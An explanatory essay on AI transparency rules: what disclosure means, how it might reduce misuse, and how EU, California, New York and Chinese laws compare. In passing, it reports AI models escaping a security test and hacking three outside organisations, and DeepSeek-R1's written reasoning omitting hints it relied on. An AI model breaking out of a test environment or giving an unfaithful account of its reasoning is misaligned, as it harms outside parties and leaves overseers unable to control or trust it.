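# Transparency requirements for generative AI and large language models: what the term means and whether transparency can reduce misuse

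## How disclosure could reduce misuse

Transparency requirements for generative AI are rules under which companies that build or offer AI systems disclose information about them, such as what data went into a model, how it performed in safety tests, what protections surround it and how people have abused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses "generative AI" for systems that can create text, images, audio and video. Some of the rules are now law, and others are voluntary promises by companies. Supporters defend them on several grounds, including copyright, competition and public trust. They also argue that disclosure could make misuse rarer or more difficult. That argument needs to explain how, because publishing information does not by itself prevent misuse.

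Transparency, in the broad sense, is the availability of information about an AI system or its developer, though people also use the word in several narrower senses. A disclosure is one act of giving such information to the public, a regulator, a customer or a researcher the company has vetted.

### Models, safeguards and the people involved

A large language model is a generative model that works mainly with text. It calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its calculations depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each processing unit in the model acts on the next. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these numbers during training by comparing the model's output with real examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong.

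The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says that general-purpose models are first trained on billions or trillions of examples, including material from across the internet. These examples are called training data, and this stage takes weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on narrower material and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer.

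Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping people cause harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or staff who watch accounts for signs of abuse. If a developer releases the weights publicly, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters or the monitoring.

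The developer trains the model and decides how to release it, a deployer builds it into a product, and the user types the requests. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a shop may also run its customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from someone else. The developer knows most about the model, the deployer knows most about the product, and neither may know what a user does with an answer after copying it.

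### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In a case OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, people using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. They used the chatbot to write advertisements, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to the Reuters report *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026).

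A malfunction is harmful model behaviour that no user intended. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, after a set-up error left them with access to the open internet (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

The two cases differ in intent rather than in the type of harm. Criminals and spies also use Claude to break into networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a series of such operations, in which people picked the targets and the model did much of the technical work. That is misuse, even though the damage to the victim may look the same as in the botched test. The distinction is less clear when someone tricks a model into dropping its safeguards and then uses the answer to hurt somebody. A safeguard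 has failed, but the harm is still misuse because a person intended it.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same distinction, and *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists deceptive practices and security attacks separately from faults of quality and reliability. The distinction matters for disclosure because a developer that learns of a malfunction can look for the cause and repair it, whereas a person misusing the model will look for a way around the repair.

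### From a disclosure to less misuse

The theory of how disclosure changes behaviour is older than generative AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eight American disclosure policies, on matters ranging from toxic pollution to heart surgery. They described a chain reaction in which an organisation discloses information, the people who read it change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its own behaviour.

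Since 1998, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. By contrast, labelling dangerous chemicals in workplaces had little effect, partly because many workers could not easily act on the information by changing jobs or persuading a manager to buy different chemicals.

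For disclosure to reduce AI misuse, it must be true and specific, and it must reach someone who can act on it. That recipient must then act in a way that makes misuse rarer or harder.

To help reduce misuse, a disclosure must be specific. An engineer who learns that a certain kind of request gets past a certain filter knows where to look, but nobody can act on a statement that a company takes safety seriously. The disclosure must also be true, which readers often cannot check. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an instrumental goal for this reason, because it provides a foundation for accountability but often needs some means of verification as well.

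Several kinds of recipient might act:

- **A developer** can fix a safeguard, or check whether its own models have a weakness that another company has reported. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company, Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs and found its own three incidents, ABC News reports. Those were malfunctions, but a report of misuse could set off the same kind of search.
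- **A platform** can block an account. OpenAI banned accounts that a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, was using for romance and investment fraud, and blocked new registrations as well, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026).
- **A customer**, such as a bank choosing a model for its chatbot, can go elsewhere if a supplier's safeguards look weak.
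- **A regulator** can investigate, and where the law allows it can fine a company or order a change. Governments also buy AI systems and write policy, and Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure helps with those jobs too.
- **A target** can become wary. Someone who has read about fake dating services may not send the money.

The *International AI Safety Report* finds that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely as others to be manipulated. This weakens the argument that disclosure protects people by making them wary. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can also help, although they can seldom block misuse themselves. They are often the first to notice a harm, and they can put technical documents into words that regulators and the public will use.

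Some experimental evidence suggests that the recipient's position affects whether disclosure works. Kosack and Fung reviewed 16 experiments on transparency and development, 11 of which succeeded, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance*. Success was more likely where people had other providers to turn to or where officials were willing to act. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, says that all three experiments with willing officials succeeded, while the one with little competition and unresponsive officials failed. These numbers are very small, and the experiments covered areas like schooling, nursing and public spending. The results support the idea that a recipient needs both the power and the will to act, but they don't show how often an AI company or a regulator has both.

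Disclosure can also change what people do without serving the policy's purpose. Fung, Graham and Weil say that such a policy has effects but is not effective. For example, shoppers who read a nutrition label might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, without improving their heart health. Similarly, closing a scammer's account does little to reduce misuse if the scammer opens another that afternoon.

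### Why the steps multiply

An invented example shows how much can go missing along the way. Suppose a law obliges developers to report weaknesses in their safeguards, and suppose that:

- the chance that a report is true and specific enough to use is 0.8;
- if it is, the chance that it reaches someone able to act is 0.5;
- if it reaches such a person, the chance that they act is 0.5;
- if they act, the chance that misuse becomes harder is 0.4.

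The chance that the whole chain holds is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

or 8 percent. None of the four numbers looks hopeless alone. Each is a conditional chance, so the 0.4 applies only to the cases in which somebody has already acted, and multiplying is the right thing to do.

If lawmakers made every report true and specific, raising 0.8 to 1, the result would rise only to 10 percent. If instead everyone who received a report and could act on it did so, the result would be 16 percent. Better reports help, but in this example most of the loss happens after publication.

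Sending a report to several recipients improves the odds that it makes misuse harder. Suppose three recipients act independently, each with the same chances as before. If the report is sound, each succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and multiplying by the 0.8 chance that the report is sound gives roughly 22 percent. Real recipients are probably less independent, since a platform may wait for the regulator to act and the same vague sentence may confuse all of them. The 8 percent for one recipient and 22 percent for three are only the chances of making misuse harder at all, and don't measure how much harder.

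### The net effect

Attackers can read too. A full account therefore has to subtract something:

net effect = harm prevented through recipients − harm added because attackers also read the disclosure

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report prevents 100 units of harm when every step in the chain succeeds, so that an average report prevents 8. If the same report has a 5 percent chance of helping an attacker do 100 units of extra harm, the net gain is 3. If that chance is 10 percent, the report does 2 units more harm than good. The attacker also needs fewer steps to succeed, because there is no committee or customer to persuade.

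Some evidence from ordinary software supports this worry. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets.

The harm from a disclosure includes only what attackers would not have learned otherwise. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Secrecy works well against an attacker who gets one attempt, as in a raid on a military base, but much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt. A public chatbot seems closer to the second case, at least for weaknesses that a patient user could find by typing. However, Shevlane and Dafoe, in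 *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that conclusions about software flaws also apply to AI research. They say that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible.

Anthropic says that in each case in its September 2026 report it disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The company had found the activity itself, so it could have closed the accounts and improved the safeguards without telling anyone. The benefits of disclosure are therefore only what other people did because they were told, and anything the company did because it knew it would have to tell them.

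### How a misuser differs from a careless firm

Most disclosure rules, such as American rollover ratings for cars, were designed with careless firms and uninformed buyers in mind. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how buyers would use the ratings to choose safer cars, and how makers of top-heavy vehicles would lose sales and improve their designs. The firm that discloses is also the one whose behaviour needs to change, and it wants the people who read the ratings to buy its cars.

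A misuser is in neither position. The people behind the fake dating service published no safety information and had no reputation under their own names to protect. Their victims were not choosing between AI models, and many may not have known that a chatbot wrote the advertisement, so they could not punish OpenAI by switching to a competitor. The scammers were the ones using the product, and disclosing that a model has weak safeguards may attract scammers even if it drives away more careful customers, such as banks.

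Disclosure can put pressure on developers because, like carmakers, they have sales and reputations to lose. A regulator or a large customer may also push them to tighten their safeguards. But this pressure affects misusers only indirectly, by making the product harder to abuse, and it does little if they can use another product instead. The other way disclosure can reduce misuse is by informing someone who can obstruct the misuser, such as the platform that hosts the account.

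People who misuse AI models adapt to efforts to stop them. Anthropic reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection. A description of how a group of scammers works is useful only until they change their methods, so a disclosure about misuse can be accurate when it is written but of little use by the time a recipient acts on it.

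## Competing definitions of a transparent AI system

Most organisations that publish principles for AI ask for transparency, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments, research institutions and non-profit groups. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle.

The 73 documents differ in what they mean by transparency. Jobin and colleagues counted eight related terms under it, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. Many of the guidelines called for organisations to disclose more, but the details varied widely. Some writers wanted the source code, while others wanted to know how a system uses data, what its limitations are, who is responsible for it or how much money has gone into AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed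 audits, while most of the proposals for technical solutions came from companies. In 13 of the documents, the writers did not specify whom they were addressing.

The sources in the review wanted transparency mainly to minimise harm and improve AI, though some cared about legal requirements or public trust. They covered deliberate misuse, such as malicious hacking, under a separate principle of avoiding harm. The review predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how loosely people used the word "transparency" than of what they now want from chatbot companies.

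Four years later, Mei, Saxon and colleagues found much the same confusion in AI research. Their paper, *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), lists seven definitions, from telling consumers how a company handles their data to publishing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce a result. In their view, policymakers make vague demands and engineers then build solutions that may not address the original concern. The two groups also use different terms. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) lists accountability, legibility and redress for policymakers, and interpretability, intelligibility and recourse for technologists.

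### Five senses of the term

When people ask for transparency in generative AI, they usually mean interpretability, explanation, developer disclosure, openness or notice. ITI, a technology trade group, accepts all of these except openness as forms of transparency.

Transparency can also mean interpretability, a sense used mainly by researchers, in which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, call this mechanistic understanding and contrast it with functional understanding, which is knowing what a model can and can't do. A simple model can be interpretable by design. If a bank's software rejects every applicant with more than three missed payments, anyone can follow the rule. For a language model, a researcher would need to show which parts of the network cause a certain behaviour, and that explanation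 would have to pass tests. For example, if a group of units is thought to make the model refuse dangerous requests, switching those units off should stop the refusals.

Among kinds of misuse, interpretability could most directly affect jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. A developer who knows why a trick works may be able to fix the cause rather than block one wording at a time. Interpretability would help much less against a scammer who asks for an ordinary advertisement, because nothing in the request warrants a refusal and the model is working as intended.

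Explanation means giving users what they need to judge whether to rely on a system. Researchers who study how people use computers tend to favour this sense, as do many consumer regulators. Mei and colleagues want explanations to be honest, understandable to the user and informative about what the user has seen the system do. None of this requires a full account of how the system works. For example, American lenders must give a specific reason when they turn down a loan. Bell and colleagues describe the standard codes for these reasons, one of which is that the applicant has too many recently opened accounts with balances. A chatbot might link to the web pages it used for its answer.

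An interpretable system can still give poor explanations. In an experiment that Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe, showing people the inner workings of a simple statistical model made them worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Other studies found that people were more likely to follow an AI system's incorrect advice when they were given an explanation. Explanations could help against misuse when someone has planted false information for a chatbot to repeat, since a user who sees the source might become suspicious. They offer little protection when the user is causing the harm.

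Developer disclosure means that the company tells outsiders how it built and tested a model and how people use it. Policymakers often use "transparency" in this sense, as do some developers. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes the core purpose of transparency as "giving the public clear visibility into AI development practices". *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, separates the transparency of the process behind a system from the transparency of its decisions. Developer disclosure mostly concerns the process. A company could meet this definition with documents about its training data, safety tests and policies, and with reports of abuse. Scorecards such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index check for this kind of information.

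This sense is relevant to more kinds of misuse than the others. A report on a fraud operation can help another company find the same people on its own service, and a regulator can use test results on hacking or weapons to see which safeguards need attention. A company can publish both without understanding how its model works internally.

Openness means that the developer releases the model itself and the materials behind it. Open-source programmers and academic researchers often use the word this way, and openness also appeals to governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, divide it into three parts:

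- **Open weights:** anyone can download the trained model, run it and change it.
- **Open data:** the developer publishes all or most of the training data, or identifies the sources precisely enough for others to largely rebuild the collection.
- **Open pipeline:** the developer publishes the code and documentation for processing the data, training the model and testing it.

They call a model fully transparent only if it has all three. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Meta's Llama 4 has only open weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has none of the three. Openness could reduce or increase any misuse that depends on getting past a safeguard, because outside researchers can study the safeguards and misusers can remove them.

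Even a fully open model requires some trust. Training is random enough that the same code and data will not produce the same weights twice, and very few organisations could afford to repeat it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

Regulators concerned with deception define transparency as notice, which means telling people that they are dealing with AI. PANELFIT, a European project that produced guidelines for technology researchers, treats notice as a right. Its guidelines add that people should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it. A sentence on a screen would meet the basic requirement, and a visible label on a video might too. The relevant misuse is impersonation, including romance scams and deepfakes. But scammers have good reason to leave the notice out, so it can help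 only if a company or platform adds it without their cooperation. Researchers have tested whether people change their behaviour when they see a notice.

### What the official definitions cover

The official definitions mostly combine several of these senses. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability" (quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, an online guide to the Act). Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built or how it reached a result. The definition also includes making people aware when they "communicate or interact with an AI system", "duly informing deployers of the capabilities and limitations" of the system, and telling the people it affects about their rights.

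That definition covers explanation, notice and a limited form of developer disclosure. A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not impose a duty. According to Mondaq's *the legal implications of transparency related to artificial intelligence*, the June 2023 draft had nearly the same words in an article on principles for all AI systems. The Act is more specific about systems it classes as high-risk. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 72*, the design of such a system should let deployers understand how it works. Deployers are the businesses or public bodies using the system, and their needs may be very different from those of a member of the public.

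The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a longer definition. Its principle on transparency and explainability, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), asks for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" and gives four purposes for it:

- to give people "a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations";
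- to make them aware when they are interacting with AI, including at work;
- "where feasible and useful", to tell them in plain language about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output;
- to let people whom the system has harmed challenge its output.

The OECD revised the recommendation in 2024, partly to clarify what information organisations should provide. It also added a reference to "intentional misuse", but under the principle on human rights and democratic values, which addresses misuse through safeguards such as human oversight. The recommendation treats misuse and transparency as separate subjects, as did the older guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Its transparency principle is for people who use AI or are affected by its decisions, and does not specifically cover informing a security team about an attacker.

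NIST, the American standards agency, defines transparency more narrowly in its 2023 risk management framework, as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. NIST treats explainability and interpretability as separate properties. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means for the user.

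None of these definitions requires a developer to release a model's weights. The people applying them can also disagree about what is "appropriate", "meaningful" or "feasible". Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares AI rules around the world and finds that governments share concerns about transparency but choose different requirements. More precise wording might not quickly resolve disagreements over meaning. The EU's data protection law of 2016 mentions a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and Bell and colleagues found that in 2022 legal scholars were still debating when the right applied and what counted as an explanation.

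### Why older explanation methods transfer poorly

Before large language models, researchers had developed many ways to explain the output of smaller ones. A popular method, called LIME, builds a simple copy of the model's behaviour around one particular case. Take a spam filter that gives each email a score from 0 to 1. The software deletes different combinations of words from the email, records the filter's score each time and finds the weights that best fit a formula like

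score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here b is a constant, and each z is 1 if the corresponding word is still in the email and 0 if the software has deleted it. The formula is only an approximation, but a person can read it. If the weight for "prize" is 0.5 and the weight for "Tuesday" is 0.01, "prize" did far more to make the email look like spam.

Liao and Wortman Vaughan argue that methods like this are hard to use on language models. A chatbot can accept and produce almost any text, so a simple copy of it is difficult to build. Its answer may be a thousand words long, rather than a single number like the spam filter's, and deleting one word from the question can change the whole answer. The formula could explain the probability of a single next word, but that would not explain the argument of an essay.

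Other methods need materials that companies often keep private. Some work backwards through the model's weights to estimate how much each input word mattered, and others search the training data for the examples that most influenced an answer. Some calculations are also impractical because the models are so large. And if a model uses different internal processes for different tasks, a good explanation of how it translates may not help explain how it does arithmetic.

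A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also generated text, and it may not describe the process that produced the answer. Liao and Wortman Vaughan reproduce an example from a study of an early version of GPT-4. In one session, the model listed "teacher" among the jobs that are feminine by default in Portuguese. In another, it translated "teacher" with the masculine noun, and its explanation was that Portuguese nouns are masculine by default. The two explanations contradict each other, although each sounds reasonable alone.

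Access is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023, because researchers can now download the weights of large models such as Llama 4 and, for a few models like OLMo, study the training data too. Methods for looking inside models have also improved. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation in one of its Claude models and found, for instance, that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, a representation of the rhyming word was active before it began the second line. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many models now also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, though that text can omit things that influenced the answer.

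Understanding a whole model is still much harder than understanding a few of its behaviours. According to Zingg and colleagues (2026), the difficulty of interpreting weights is one reason the public can't check a language model the way it can check open-source software, where people can read the code and see what the program should do.

### Seeing a system and being able to change it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that many calls for transparency mistakenly assume that observing a system gives people insight, and that this insight gives them the knowledge to govern it. They set out ten limits to this ideal, several of which apply to AI companies.

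People can look inside a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the design and still could not identify exactly where the fault was. A system can also change after the disclosure, so even the full code and training data describe it only at one moment. Organisations can also hide things by publishing too much, like a company that answers a records request with hundreds of reams of printed paper.

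Transparency can also fail when an organisation is powerful. Ananny and Crawford point out that exposure works by shaming people, and some organisations can withstand it. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have carried on despite repeated calls for transparency. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, make sense of it and decide what to do. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system rather than only inside it, at the people, institutions and practices around the software. For a chatbot scam, that would include the payment service and the dating site as well as the model.

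Ananny and Crawford identify places where disclosure can fail, but they do not measure how often it does. The restaurant grades in Los Angeles suggest that detailed understanding isn't always necessary, since diners could act on a single letter. But diners could also easily eat somewhere else, so the case supports Ananny and Crawford's point about power.

The usual reply is that disclosure works better when its designers start with what the recipient needs. Liao and Wortman Vaughan say that people seek information to do something, such as fix a model or contest a decision, and that a disclosure should be judged by whether it helps them do it. Bell and colleagues propose a similar approach and apply it to software that Portugal's national employment agency uses to rate unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors use the ratings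 when assigning people to training or other help. A counsellor may want to know how far to trust a rating, while the unemployed person may want to know how to challenge it, so one document is unlikely to serve both.

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, go further towards meeting the objection about power. They draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use it. They add that meaningful transparency must connect to people's lives and give them some way to act. One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had no easy way to share information about the people who commissioned the tasks until a separate tool, Turkopticon, let them do so. They could then act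 together to get better work.

This reply is persuasive about understanding, but a clearer document doesn't give anybody the authority to order a change. Murray-Rust and colleagues include action in their definition for this reason, though that means a company can't be transparent in their sense just by writing better documents.

Misuse complicates this further because some users are the people the disclosure is meant to obstruct. In one study that Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe, people who used AI to write code wanted explanations mainly to help them write better prompts, and a fraudster may want the same thing. Designing disclosure around the user makes sense for the unemployed person in Portugal, but information about how people get past a safeguard is more useful to the staff who maintain it.

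### DeepSeek-R1 by all five senses

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1 in January 2025, and many people praised it as unusually open. Whether R1 was transparent depends on the definition of transparency.

R1 does poorly by the standard of interpretability. Anyone can inspect its 671 billion weights, but nobody can fully explain how they produce an answer. Researchers can at least run experiments on its internals, which they can't do with a closed model.

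R1 does better on explanation because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a user with a maths problem can check the steps and find an error. The reasoning is less reliable as an account of what influenced the answer. When Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions in 2025, R1's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 39 percent of the cases where the model had used it.

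DeepSeek's record on developer disclosure is mixed and changed over time. It published a paper that explained how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers and described approaches that had failed. The paper contained little about the training data, and its test results mostly covered abilities such as maths and coding. In a later version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek added safety tests and acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content. A regulator interested in misuse would have learned much more from the second version, but it appeared eight months after the weights were released.

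R1 passes one of Zingg and colleagues' three tests for openness. DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, including for profit. It did not release the training data or the full training code, so R1 is open-weight but not fully transparent.

If transparency means notice that one is dealing with an AI, whether DeepSeek's model is transparent depends on the product that uses it. DeepSeek's own chatbot is clearly an AI service. But a scammer can download the weights, give the model a human name and a photograph, and use it to write to strangers on a dating site. Nothing in the weights forces the scammer to tell those strangers that an AI is writing to them.

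Someone who values openness could therefore rank R1 above a closed model whose developer publishes detailed safety reports, while someone who values developer disclosure could rank the closed model higher. The two aims can also conflict. The developer of a closed model can monitor user accounts, find a fraud operation and report what it saw. DeepSeek can do that for people who use its own service, but not for those who run copies of R1 on their own computers.

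## From calls for transparency to legal duties

The OECD's recommendation on AI names no company, document or date, so a developer can endorse it without publishing anything. A law has to be more exact before anyone can enforce it. Seven elements turn a call for transparency into a duty:

- **A named party:** the law identifies who must disclose. Otherwise the developer of a model and the shop that runs a chatbot on it can each leave the job to the other.
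- **A trigger:** an event, such as the release of a model, brings the duty into effect.
- **Specified content:** the company knows what to disclose, and an outsider can see if something is missing.
- **A recipient:** the information goes to the public, an agency or a customer.
- **A deadline:** test results that arrive a year after release don't help a customer who is choosing a model now.
- **An enforcer:** an official can act when a company discloses nothing.
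- **A penalty:** breaking the rule costs the company something.

A duty can pass this test for legal force without reducing misuse. For example, a law could have all seven elements but only require companies to list the languages their chatbots support.

### A call and a statute compared

The California report on frontier AI is a careful example of a general call for transparency. Bommasani and colleagues wrote it to set out principles for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They did not argue for or against any particular bill, so they had no reason to name an enforcer or a fine. Three months later, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Among other things, it requires a "transparency report" for each new frontier model (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

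| Element | The California report | SB 53's transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Named party | "Industry" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Trigger | None | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Content | Four broad areas, including data acquisition and testing before release | Seven basic facts about the model, plus summaries of risk assessments from the larger companies |
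| Recipient | Consumers, the public and policymakers | Anyone who visits the developer's website |
| Deadline | None | On or before the day of release |
| Enforcer | None | California's Attorney General |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, for the larger companies only |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish the basic facts and report serious incidents, but its penalty clause covers only a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a very large model would have the same duties but face no fine under the Act for breaching them.

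SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### The duties now on the books

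The table below covers the main duties in the European Union, California, New York and China as of December 2026. Fines are maximums, and the dates show when each duty began or will begin to apply.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline and start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of chatbots and generative systems, and deployers who publish deepfakes or certain AI-written text | A person meets the system, or the system produces content | Notices and machine-readable marks | The people exposed, and detection software | At first contact; 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
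| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | A model goes on the EU market | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | The EU's AI Office on request, companies that build on the model, and the public | From release; 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
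| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A model enters that category, or a serious incident occurs | Risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reports | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Incidents without undue delay; 2 August 2025 | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
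| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative systems | A system released since 2022 becomes available to Californians | Documentation of training data | The public | Before the system becomes available; 1 January 2026 | None named | None stated |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative systems with over 1 million monthly users | The system is open to people in California | A detection tool, and visible and hidden marks | Users and viewers | When the system creates content; 2 August 2026 under AB 853 | Attorney General, and city and county lawyers | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |
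| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Release of a model, or a critical safety incident | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Release of a model, or a safety incident | Safety framework and incident reports | The public, and a state office | Incidents within 72 hours; 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
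| China's labelling measures | Generation services, platforms and app stores | Someone creates or posts synthetic content | Visible labels, and hidden labels in file data | Viewers and platforms | On creation or posting; 1 September 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Set by other laws |

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that, according to KPMG (2026), builds on those of California and New York. Among other things, it requires developers of large frontier models to publish information about their safety protocols and risk assessments and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

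Coverage under the American frontier laws depends on the size of the developer and its models, and under the AI Transparency Act it depends on the number of users. China's measures apply to anyone who runs a service that makes or spreads synthetic content. Almost none of these duties would apply to the scammers who ran the fake dating service from ChatGPT accounts, but some might apply to the companies whose products they used.

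The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if it has similar capabilities.

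The timing of the EU's marking rule is less settled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output in a machine-readable way. In May 2026 negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on an earlier deadline, 2 December 2026. The delay did not affect the separate duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

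California has postponed its labelling law too. AB 853, which Center Forward (2026) lists among the state's more targeted AI measures, moved the start date of the AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

AB 2013 fails part of the test. It specifies what developers must publish and when, but it names no enforcer and sets no fine, so anyone who wants to enforce it has to rely on other laws, such as California's general ban on unfair business practices.

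The maximum fines also differ. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover up to €300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes its main provisions. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside auditing. The bill would also have banned the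 release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry.

According to a 2024 analysis from the California Assembly, the bill would have covered operators of large computing clusters as well as developers. Operators would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model. Amendments proposed at that stage would have started third-party audits in 2028. Under the final bill, a first violation that caused serious harm could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

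Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He also objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to prepare the report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025.

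In July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the change as a response to the report. The new bill did not include a shutdown requirement, a ban on dangerous releases or a new board. The committee called it a "light-touch approach" in which developers would have to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but the state would not set the standard.

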